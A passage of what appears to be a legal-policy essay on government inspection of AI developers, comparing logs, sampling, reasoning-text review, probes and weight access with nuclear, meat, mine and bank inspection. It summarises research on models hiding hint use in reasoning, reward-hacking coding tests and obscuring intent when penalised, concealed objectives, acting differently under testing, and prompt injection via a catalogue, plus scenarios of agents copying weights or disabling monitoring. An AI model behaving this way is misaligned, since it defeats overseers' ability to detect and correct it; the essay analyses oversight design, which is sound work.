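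A different judge of the same trial court had blocked a similar law seven years earlier. According to EPIC's *Federal Court* (2019), New York wanted Airbnb and other home-sharing companies to hand over their hosts' names, contact details and financial data. The judge relied on *Patel* and thought it would have been "unthinkable", before electronic storage, to make a whole industry copy its customer records for the city every month. Computers have made this copying easier, but it still intrudes on customers' privacy as much as before.

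### What separates the cases

| | Data | Personal use | Who gets the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine lobster boats | Position every minute while moving | Recorded in full | A fisheries database, automatically | Upheld; the lobstermen had conceded close regulation |
| Gulf charter boats | Position at least every hour | Recorded in full | The fisheries service, with access for the Coast Guard | Struck down, mainly on administrative grounds |
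| Commercial trucks | Driving hours, and position about every hour | Recorded less precisely | The trucking company, until an inspector asks | Upheld |
| New York hired cars | Start and end of every trip | Covers passengers' private journeys | The city, every month | Upheld by the trial judge; on appeal |

Whether the industry counted as closely regulated mattered more to these results than how often the boats sent readings. The lobstermen conceded the point, and Thompson lost. The charter captains contested it, and the owners won even though their boats would have sent only about one reading for every sixty from a lobster boat under way. For AI, the fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the second, and a developer would be foolish to repeat the lobstermen's concession.

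Judges have paid little attention to storage. The First Circuit never discussed how long the authorities may keep Thompson's readings, although they can learn far more about him from a year of readings than from a day's. The truck rule deals with this best. A trucking company records continuously, but officials see the data only when they inspect it, so the inspection still has a beginning and an end. An AI law on this pattern would require developers to log everything but let inspectors read only part of the log when they visit, so it would hardly need the fourth premise.

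### From a position to a full log

Suppose each of Thompson's readings takes up 50 bytes. In ten hours at sea, his boat would produce 600 of them, or 30 kilobytes. The text of the hospital's glove order came to about one megabyte, as much as his boat would send in 33 such days. The hospital's agent might handle dozens of orders in a morning.

The difference in content is larger still. A position shows where Thompson went, and someone could guess from it what he was doing. A log shows what the supply manager asked for, which suppliers the agent rejected, and what a patient wrote about her medicine. The First Circuit approved the trackers' scope because they did not report everything done aboard, whereas a full activity log records everything the agent does. The nearest equivalent on a lobster boat would be a microphone in the wheelhouse. Thompson did allege that his tracker could record sound,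 but the trial judge found from the lobstermen's own documents that it collected only time and position. The case might have gone differently if the judge had found that it recorded sound.

The argument about "mindless" devices also applies poorly to logs. Software can copy every log without singling anyone out, but an official then has to decide what to search for, and could type in the name of a journalist or of an employee who had complained. In the Maine case, both sides treated the collection of the data as the search, so the First Circuit did not have to consider who might look through it later. The freedom to pick and choose from stored data worried the Supreme Court in *Chatrie*, a criminal case, but an inspector with a database of full logs would have much the same freedom unless the statute removed it.

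A much smaller feed would fit the Maine ruling better. For the glove order, it might contain one line giving the time, the agent's number, the type of action, whether a person had approved it, and whether the monitoring software was running. That is roughly equivalent to a boat's position at sea. If the company's industry were closely regulated, a court that followed the First Circuit would probably allow it. Even this feed could reveal secrets, though. A rival who saw when a developer's agents started large training runs would learn something about its plans, as a rival lobsterman would from seeing where Thompson sets his traps.

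How the agency collected the feed would also matter. If the agency installed its own program on the developer's servers, the developer could raise the trespass objection that Thompson raised too late. The developer would have much less to object to if it sent the log lines itself.

### What a sample catches

Even if the First Circuit is right that the method need not be the least intrusive available, Congress would still have to decide what a permanent feed of logs would add beyond a sample. Suppose a developer's internal agents run 50,000 sessions a quarter. The tight version of the inspection law would have inspectors draw 500 of them at random, or 1 percent.

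If an inspector reads a random share *p* of all sessions, and *k* of the sessions contain a violation, the chance of catching at least one is close to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The inspector misses each bad session with probability 1 − *p*, and finds nothing only by missing all *k*. If a software fault has let agents skip a required approval in 300 sessions, and the inspector reads 1 percent of all sessions, the chance of missing all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and one is enough to expose the fault and justify demanding the other sessions.

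If an inspector reads a random 1 percent of sessions and 69 of all the sessions are bad, the chance of finding at least one bad session is about half. With ten bad sessions, the chance is below 10 percent. If an agent did something terrible only once, the inspector would find it 1 percent of the time. A larger sample hardly helps in that case, because the inspector would have to read 95 percent of all sessions to have a 95 percent chance of finding the bad one.

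These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every violation they read. If they missed half of those violations, the chance of finding the approval fault would drop from 95 to 78 percent. A live feed of full logs would have the same weakness on a larger scale, since no agency could employ enough people to read 50,000 sessions a quarter from every developer. In practice, software would read them, and it could just as well run inside the company and send the agency only an alert.

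Suppose such software catches nine violations in ten and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. It would have a 90 percent chance of catching the single terrible session, and would send about 50 harmless sessions to a human reader. The random sample exposes 500 sessions to a reader and has a 1 percent chance of including the terrible one. These figures are invented, and real software might do much worse. It would also look only for the kinds of violation its designers had thought of, and a developer might quietly make it less sensitive. Inspectors could test it by planting fake violations, and could still read a small random sample of sessions to learn what it misses.

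Alerts don't avoid the Fourth Amendment, because a court may well treat screening that a statute orders as the government's own search. But an alert can contain as little as a session number and the rule the agent appears to have broken. An official who wanted to read the session could then give a judge a specific reason for the search.

### Which risks could justify a live feed

If the law already requires a company to keep its logs, a live feed also gives officials a copy that the company can't delete and the chance to act within minutes. Daily fingerprints of the logs would already expose most tampering, so the case for continuous access depends mostly on speed. It is persuasive only where one event could do great harm within hours and officials could stop it.

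A few risks meet that description. An agent might start copying a frontier model's weights to a computer outside the company, or an agent that controls part of a power grid might begin acting without approval. Someone might also switch off the monitoring on either agent. The government could detect these events from how much data is leaving the weight store, whether a person approved the action, and whether the monitoring is on, without receiving prompts or conversations. It would need staff who watch these signals day and night and have the authority to intervene, because checking the feed the next morning would be little better than reading a stored log.

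Sampling is enough for repeated failures, such as skipped approvals or incomplete records, because they leave many traces and a few weeks' delay in finding them is tolerable. It is also enough for hospitals' glove orders, if those need federal inspection at all. Automatic alerts suit violations that are rare and serious but easy to describe in advance, such as an agent ordering a restricted chemical that will take a week to arrive. An official then has time to read the alert, get a warrant and stop the delivery.

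The hardest case is an agent that deceives its developer once, in a way that nobody has written a rule to detect. A 1 percent sample and the alerts would almost certainly both miss it. A live feed might not help either, because every line of the log could look normal. An inspector might have to examine the reasoning behind the agent's actions to notice the deception.

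## Inspecting reasoning text, activations and weights

The fifth premise is that an inspector who may read an agent's log may also examine what the model computed before it acted. If the hospital's agent followed an instruction hidden in a supplier's catalogue and ordered the most expensive gloves, an inspector could investigate why by reading its written reasoning, measuring its activations or studying its weights. The weights are the hardest of the three to learn from and the most valuable to a thief.

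### How far to trust written reasoning

An inspector can read written reasoning without special tools because it is ordinary prose. The agent may have written that it noticed the supplier's instruction and decided to follow it, but it may also have followed the instruction and written only about the quality of the gloves.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' reasoning text leaves out something that influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

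Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. At OpenAI, they used one model to monitor another that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by getting tests to pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60 percent when it could see only the actions.

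These results are compatible because a model can take a hint without working anything out, whereas a complicated cheat requires planning, and models do much of their planning in their reasoning text. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. All three studies used models that developers have since replaced, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

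An incriminating passage is therefore a good reason to look further, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of innocence. The hidden catalogue line is more like the hint than the complicated cheat, so the reasoning might well not mention it.

Baker and colleagues also tried penalising the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning showed the intention less often. If inspectors fined companies for what they found in reasoning text, companies would likewise have an incentive to train their models to produce harmless-looking text, which would make the text worthless as evidence. An inspection law would do better to penalise what agents do and to require developers to disclose any training that rewards or punishes the content of the reasoning.

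### Probes and replays

Activations and weights are numbers, and an inspector who read them directly would learn nothing about gloves. One tool for interpreting activations is a probe, a small program trained on examples to recognise a pattern, such as the difference between honest and deceptive answers. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into simpler patterns, which researchers then try to label.

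Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested probes on an open model from Meta, including in a scenario where the model concealed insider trading. A probe set to wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

Suppose those rates held for the developer with 50,000 sessions a quarter, one of which was deceptive. The probe would flag about 500 harmless sessions and very probably catch the deceptive one. A random sample of 500 would take as long to read and would almost certainly miss it. So a probe could be very useful for choosing what to read, even though a flag would almost always be a false alarm and could not by itself justify a penalty. It is very uncertain, however, whether a probe trained on staged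 deception would recognise real deception.

Examining a model's internal computation can show that its own account of its work is wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. But the team reported that its methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

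*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that came closer to an inspection. The researchers trained a model to pursue a goal it would not readily admit to, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is good evidence that deep access helps, but it does not show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

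For the glove order, a much simpler method might work best. The inspector could have the developer rerun the session 100 times with the hidden catalogue line and 100 times without it. If the agent chose the expensive gloves 90 times with the line and 12 times without it, the line almost certainly caused the choice, whatever reason appeared in the reasoning text. This requires the exact log and an archived copy of the right version of the model, but the inspector doesn't need to hold the weights. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, which limits any such trial.

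### Books, machinery or private deliberation

A court deciding whether inspectors may examine a model's internal states would probably ask whether those states resemble the records or the car parts that officers could inspect in the junkyard case.

Saved reasoning text is most like the books. Congress can require a company to keep it, as New York required a police book, and inspectors could read it under the same limits as the rest of the log. The comparison is imperfect because a police book contains a few prescribed entries, while reasoning text can contain anything the agent came across. A statute that added "and all reasoning" to the list of records would make the inspection's scope much harder to limit.

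The text also resembles private deliberation, like a memo in which an employee thinks through a purchase. This resemblance gives the company limited protection, because agencies and opponents in lawsuits regularly obtain companies' internal memos, and the model has no privacy of its own. The main exception is for communications with lawyers. If a developer's legal department used an agent to prepare for a lawsuit, the agent's reasoning might repeat legal advice, and the statute would need a way to keep such sessions from inspectors.

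Weights and activations are more like machinery. A mine inspector can measure the gas in the air and check that the ventilation fan works, but doesn't take the fan away. On this analogy, inspectors could test the model where it runs, but would need further justification to copy it. The argument for inspecting without a warrant is also weaker for weights than for junkyard parts, which can disappear overnight. If a developer had already given the agency a fingerprint of its weights, the developer could not alter them unnoticed while an inspector sought a warrant.

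### Regulation AT and the traders' source code

The closest American precedent is an attempt to let the government inspect the source code of trading software. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, proposed rules for automated trading called Regulation AT. Firms would have had to keep the source code of their trading algorithms and a history of changes, and treat them like their other books and records. The CFTC and the Department of Justice could already inspect those records on request, so neither would have needed a subpoena to see the code.

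Trading firms and their associations objected that code, unlike a ledger of past trades, can reveal how a firm will trade in the future, and that a rival who knew this could trade against it. They also doubted that the government could protect the code. Earlier that year, the federal personnel office had disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 20 million people. CFTC commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo became the proposal's best-known critic. He argued that a subpoena gives owners due process before the government takes their property.

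In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that would require officials to have either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners had to authorise. Giancarlo dissented, because a special call would still let the agency get the code without the protections of a subpoena. He became acting chairman two months later, and the proposal stalled. In June 2020, under his successor Heath Tarbert, the CFTC withdrew it and instead proposed general principles for the exchanges to apply.

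No court ever ruled on Regulation AT, so it doesn't settle the constitutional question. It is still discouraging for the fifth premise, because the agency couldn't win acceptance for warrantless access to code even in futures trading, a heavily regulated business whose firms were used to inspection. European law, by contrast, gives regulators access to source code in some circumstances.

The case for taking weights is weaker than the CFTC's case for taking source code was. An engineer can often work out what a trading program will do by reading it, so the CFTC would have learned a good deal from each file. An official would learn very little from a file of weights without running the model, and a thief could use the file immediately.

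### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to register its pesticides for sale. It objected to a law that let the agency use the data when assessing competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

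Whether using or disclosing Monsanto's data was a taking depended on the law in force when the company submitted each batch. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 companies knew that the agency might use and disclose their data. The Supreme Court reasoned that if a company knows the conditions, and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest, submitting data in exchange for a registration "can hardly be called a taking".

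A developer that trained a model after Congress had made inspection a condition of its licence would be in the same position as Monsanto after 1978. The government would have a harder case for models that already existed, but only briefly, because developers replace their models so often. Even a developer that won would ordinarily receive money, which could be a great deal for the weights of a frontier model, rather than an order to stop the inspections.

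Inspection also harms a trade secret less than publication does. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part in *Monsanto*, thought it important to distinguish public disclosure from use "entirely within EPA". A trade secret remains secret if the inspector who sees it doesn't disclose it, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, but added that government health and safety inspections will generally not be takings.

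Oregon's drug-price law gives some idea of how AI developers would respond to inspection. The 2018 law requires manufacturers to report their costs, their profits and the reasons for large price increases. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and Oregon had never published any of the information claimed as secret. The court ruled that the public-interest exception was not a taking on its face, though a particular disclosure still might be. AI developers would presumably also label almost everything a trade secret, so an inspection law would need someone to judge those claims quickly.

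### xAI's challenge to California

A major current dispute over forced disclosure by AI companies is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data on their websites. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) lists the summary's required contents, including the data's sources and size and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued on 29 December 2025. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports xAI's argument that the law would give competitors "a roadmap" to how it trains its models.

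On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI's property claim failed at this stage because the company had not identified a specific secret that the summary would reveal. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, had expected this difficulty. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the filter, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries.

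An inspector who demanded weights would lose that advantage, because the developer could point to a single file that it had spent heavily to create and guarded closely. California's early success on the property claim therefore does little to help a government that wants to copy models.

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws:

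- Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it.
- Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech, requires a law to advance a substantial interest directly without demanding more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, is the most lenient. It covers disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most of them pass.

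Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) note in *Trade Secrets 2026* that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but not the likelihood needed to block the law.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief in which the institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, took California's side and argued for a relaxed test. The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends, and the court had published no decision by 28 November.

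### Telling the public and telling an inspector

AB 2013 makes companies speak to the public, while an inspection would give information to officials who could keep it confidential. In the Oregon drug case, the Ninth Circuit gave several reasons for treating the two kinds of disclosure differently. Governments routinely require reports, including tax returns and accounts of injuries from medical devices, and two other federal appeals courts had refused to treat such reports as compelled speech merely because they were compulsory. The majority favoured reserving strict scrutiny for reports that demand political or ideological statements, but it left the question open because Oregon's law survived intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on this point because he thought that making companies explain their pricing strategy compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny.

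Confidentiality does not entirely remove the First Amendment problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses report to the state on how their services might harm children. The state argued that confidential reports couldn't violate the First Amendment, but the judges objected that the law made companies give opinions on a contested subject.

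The Supreme Court may yet settle the matter. The drug makers have asked it to hear their case, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), and xAI filed a brief in March, according to the docket. Moreno (2026), in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, reports that in June the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case.

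Inspecting internal states could avoid most of this trouble if inspectors did the interpreting, because a developer that lets an official run a probe makes no statement. A law that required the developer to certify in writing that its model was "not deceptive" would demand an opinion on a question that researchers dispute. The law would be even harder to defend in court if the developer also had to publish that opinion. Courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments.

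Developers might also argue that the weights are speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely on 1990s litigation over an encryption program, in which courts treated code that people read as expressive but left open whether code that only machines read is too. The decisions aren't binding, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) describes the analysis as a starting point. The question matters more for laws that forbid a developer to release a model than for inspections, which don't restrict what the developer publishes.

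### Copies, locked rooms and limited queries

How much an inspector learns from a model, and how much a thief could gain, depends on the form of access.

| Access | Evidence gained | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| The agency takes a copy of the weights | Any test, repeated at any time, without the developer's knowledge | Highest, since one break-in could release the whole model for good |
| The inspector works on the developer's premises | Almost any test, but the developer can watch | Moderate, mainly from a dishonest inspector or a smuggled device |
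| The inspector sends queries and receives only answers | Results of tests chosen in advance | Lowest, if the answers are short |

Taking copies of a model's weights gives inspectors the most independence. They could compare this year's model with last year's, or test it for a skill the developer had overlooked. But they would need their own powerful computers and people who could use them. If ten developers each handed over a model every quarter, the agency would hold forty within a year, and the collection would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

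Patent lawsuits offer a precedent for inspecting a model on the developer's premises. A company accused of copying an invention often has to show its source code to its opponent's experts. The federal court for Silicon Valley has a model order that lets the experts read the code on a secured computer in a locked room, without internet access, and print only limited portions. Inspectors could examine an AI model in much the same way, and some AI companies already voluntarily give outside evaluators deep access. But the developer's engineers would see which tests the inspector ran and could train the next model to pass them.

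With limited queries, the inspector never sees the weights or activations. For example, the inspector might send a probe to the developer's servers, have it run over last quarter's logs, and get back the number of sessions that score above a threshold. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 trillion bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so even 1,000 well-chosen questions could extract at most 1,000 bits. That protects the model from theft, but a single answer can still reveal a secret, such as whether the developer uses a particular training method.

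The developer could cheat by running the query on a better-behaved model. To prevent this, the law could require the developer to give the agency a fingerprint of the weights whenever it put a new version into service. The inspector would check the fingerprint of the model on the server, then have that model reprocess a few logged sessions to confirm that it had produced them. Someone would also have to verify that the checking software reported accurate results, which might require a brief visit by a technician.

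Queries are also the form of access that most easily fits the *Burger* test. A statute could list the permitted queries, so a company would know in advance exactly what an inspector could learn. But a fixed list will miss kinds of deception that nobody anticipated. If an answer looked wrong, the inspector would need to work in the locked room, and by then would have a specific reason to give a judge.

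## How inspectors work in nuclear plants, slaughterhouses, mines and banks

If Congress let inspectors read AI developers' logs and test their models, the results would depend on what the inspectors noticed and what their agency did about it. Federal officials have dealt with both problems for decades in nuclear plants, slaughterhouses, mines and large banks, where they have wide access without a warrant. Each inspection system has failed badly at least once, usually when officials already had the warning signs.

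| | How often officials are there | What they may see | What they or their agency may order | Who learns the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Every working day | Records, premises and activities, with an employee's access | The agency can shut down the plant | The public, except for security matters |
| Slaughterhouses | Whenever the plant is slaughtering | Every animal and carcass, the plant and its records | An inspector can stop the line, and the agency can close the plant by suspending inspection | The plant at once, the public later |
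| Mines | At least four full inspections a year underground, two at the surface | The whole mine and its safety records | An inspector can order miners out of a dangerous area immediately | The public, except for the names of miners who complain |
| Large banks | All year at the largest, with a full examination at least annually | All the bank's affairs | The agency can fine the bank, restrict it or remove its managers | The bank, which must keep them secret |

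### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors under the Atomic Energy Act and has stationed its own inspectors at them since 1978. Its access rule, reprinted by FindLaw, requires plant owners to give these resident inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Once the inspectors have passed the usual security and radiation checks, owners must give them "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular employees. Reactor staff may not tell each other that an inspector has arrived.

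Each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In December 2022 the NRC had about 150 of them, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch repairs and ask employees about safety concerns. Specialists from regional offices come for more technical inspections.

An inspector who spends years in one plant may grow too friendly with the people who run it or get used to its faults. NRC (1997) said that keeping resident inspectors objective had been a primary concern since the programme began. A resident may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, must disclose existing relationships with its staff, and should avoid their social events. Residents also inspect other sites, which lets them compare plants.

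The agency normally publishes its findings. In a 2004 inspection letter, it gave the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 30 days to contest the severity of its violations and said the letter would be available to the public.

### Davis-Besse

Two years before that letter, Davis-Besse had come close to a serious accident. In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped sideways. Leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten through the more than six inches of steel that should have held the tube in place, leaving a cavity the size of a pineapple. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was not designed for the purpose, still held back the coolant. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004),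 an investigation by Congress's audit agency.

The corrosion had gone on for at least four years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. GAO found that they knew about nearly all of its symptoms. Between late 1998 and May 2001, the company cleaned boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times, which it had seldom needed to do before. Radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and their filters contained rust. A company official said that in 2000 he showed one resident inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs but told GAO that they would not have worried him.

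The NRC's own *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. It found that the senior resident inspector had learned of the deposits in spring 2000 but had neither told his supervisor nor followed up. Others at the agency knew of tests in which boric acid had corroded steel at up to four inches a year. The resident inspectors did not know what the rust might mean, so they never asked these colleagues about it.

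The agency's good opinion of the company made this worse. Its regional office was busy with plants that had worse records, and left a senior engineering post for Davis-Besse vacant for most of a year and later for about eight months. After the NRC introduced colour-coded ratings in 2000, the plant received only green ratings, the best, until the discovery. The company also recorded that workers had cleaned the lid, when they had left some of the acid on it.

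The limit on leakage also gave false reassurance at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage, and the plant stayed below that. The crack that caused most of the damage leaked an estimated 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit.

By autumn 2001 the NRC had good reason to suspect a leak at Davis-Besse, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes. It drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year. But officials thought they needed direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by closing the plant and looking. They settled for a shutdown in mid-February. GAO recommended written guidance on when to shut a plant, but the NRC disagreed.

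The NRC is now reducing its inspections. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) put the existing programme at 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site, which is about one person's working year. In March 2026 the commissioners voted for a smaller programme. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, it will cut the hours by 38 percent once earlier savings and proposed changes to security inspections are included. That would leave about 1,250 hours. Resident inspectors will stay, but inspectors will do some other inspections remotely.

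The agency's staff justified the cuts by citing a drop of about 60 percent since 2000 in events that could have led to serious accidents. That is a respectable argument, though Davis-Besse also appeared to have good results. The staff's list of savings even included fewer hours on boric acid corrosion. An NRC employee told CNN, in a report carried by KQ2, that "we have found stuff the plants did not find". The commissioners have asked for an assessment of the combined effects by December 2028.

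### Continuous inspection in slaughterhouses

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), has more control over the companies it inspects. Under the federal meat and poultry laws, a slaughterhouse that sells across state lines needs the government's mark of inspection on its products, so the plant has to stop if the inspectors leave. The USDA describes their job as making sure that meat and poultry are safe, wholesome and properly labelled.

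Meat inspectors look at the animals before slaughter and at every carcass afterwards. At least once per shift, they visit plants that process meat but don't slaughter animals. The Meat Institute's industry statement *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* acknowledges that inspectors can slow or stop the line in any plant. Federal law makes it a felony for a meat inspector to accept a gift from a meat company, whatever the reason.

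Inspectors see every carcass, but each look can be brief. Under the poultry system that FSIS introduced in 2014, a line could run at 140 birds a minute, which gives one inspector less than half a second per bird. The newer systems therefore have the plant's own employees do more of the sorting, while government inspectors check the result and spend more time elsewhere in the plant.

Inspectors can also record a problem repeatedly without anyone fixing it. In 2024 an outbreak of listeria from a Boar's Head meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, killed ten people. Over the previous year, state inspectors working there on the federal agency's behalf had filed 69 reports of violations, some for mould, insects and meat residue on equipment. The plant kept running until the outbreak. Any of those reports could have justified a closer look at the whole plant, but the inspectors mostly treated them as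 separate cleaning jobs.

FSIS had 7,316 employees in May 2026, according to USAFacts, 26.4 percent fewer than in 2012. Investigate Midwest's *After USDA cuts, complaints over food safety spike* (2026) reports that the agency lost about 9 percent of its staff in the first half of 2025, and that complaints about meat, poultry and egg products rose that year from 1,443 to 2,016. The staff losses may have contributed to the rise, but complaints can increase for many reasons. The agency is also loosening its staffing rules. From July 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *USDA Tells Pig Inspectors*, the number of inspectors listed for each station at traditional pig slaughterhouses became a maximum, so FSIS can send fewer. The month before, FSIS wrote in a *Constituent Update* (2026) about changes for small plants that "full federal inspection remains in place".

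### Unannounced visits to mines

Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspectors work from district offices rather than at the mines. They arrive without notice, under the schedule of visits that the Supreme Court approved in *Dewey*. Under the mine law, warning anyone that an inspection is coming is a crime punishable by up to six months in jail.

MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026) reports that the agency oversaw 12,568 mines and issued 87,372 citations and orders in fiscal year 2025. Inspectors spent an average of 224 hours on site at each coal mine and 21 hours at each of the others, many of which are small quarries and gravel pits. Accidents killed 28 miners that year, compared with 242 in 1978, when the present law took effect. Much of the decline must come from better machinery and a smaller coal industry rather than inspections.

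MSHA has not always kept to the fixed schedule. DOL Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023), an audit by the Labor Department's watchdog, found that MSHA had neither completed all its mandatory inspections nor reported them accurately. National Law Review's *MSHA Faces ‘Significant Challenges’ in Meeting Its Mandate to Protect Miners* (2024) says that the agency missed nearly 1,600 inspections between fiscal years 2018 and 2021 while reporting a completion rate of almost 100 percent. According to Mining Connection, the watchdog later found that MSHA had changed its rules for mines that inspectors could not get into at first, and that 176 mines went at least two years in a row without an inspection as a result.

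Staffing is part of the problem. MSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* shows full-time posts falling from 2,152 in 2017 to 1,635 in 2026. Of these, 1,213 are in enforcement, and the agency has asked Congress for only 1,167 in 2027. It hopes software will help, and is developing headsets with cameras that point out hazards to inspectors as they walk through a mine.

### Upper Big Branch

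On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A small methane fire had ignited coal dust that the mine's operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had let build up throughout the mine.

MSHA's investigation, published in December 2011, found that the company had systematically defeated surprise inspections. When an inspector reached the gate, guards announced it by radio, and the office telephoned the crews underground. The inspector's long trip through the tunnels gave the miners time to improve the ventilation or cover coal dust with crushed limestone, which stops it from exploding. The company also kept two sets of books. Supervisors recorded hazards in an internal production and maintenance book but left some of them out of the official safety book that inspectors read. A court later sent the mine's head of security to prison for lying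 to investigators about the warnings and trying to destroy records.

But MSHA had issued 515 citations and orders at Upper Big Branch in 2009 alone. A computer error then kept the mine off a list of those in line for tougher treatment because of repeated violations. A separate panel of government health researchers concluded in 2012 that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it.

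MSHA responded with what it calls impact inspections of mines with poor records. According to Safety+Health's *MSHA crackdown yields thousands of citations*, inspectors arrived in the evening or in unmarked cars and seized the mine's telephones so that nobody on the surface could warn the crews below.

### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Several federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervise American banks. Banking law gives their examiners access to all of a bank's affairs and normally requires a full examination at least once a year. The agencies assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks, and some examiners have desks in the bank. The Comptroller's office generally reassigns a large bank's lead examiner after five years. Senior examiners who leave the government must wait a year before working for a bank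 they recently examined.

Bank examiners spend much of their time judging how well managers understand and control risk, which they can't measure with an instrument. They give the bank confidential ratings and written findings with deadlines. If the bank doesn't act, the agency can issue formal orders. The bank isn't allowed to publish the findings, partly because news of a poor rating could make depositors withdraw their money.

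The failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed how long this process can take. The parent company's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March.

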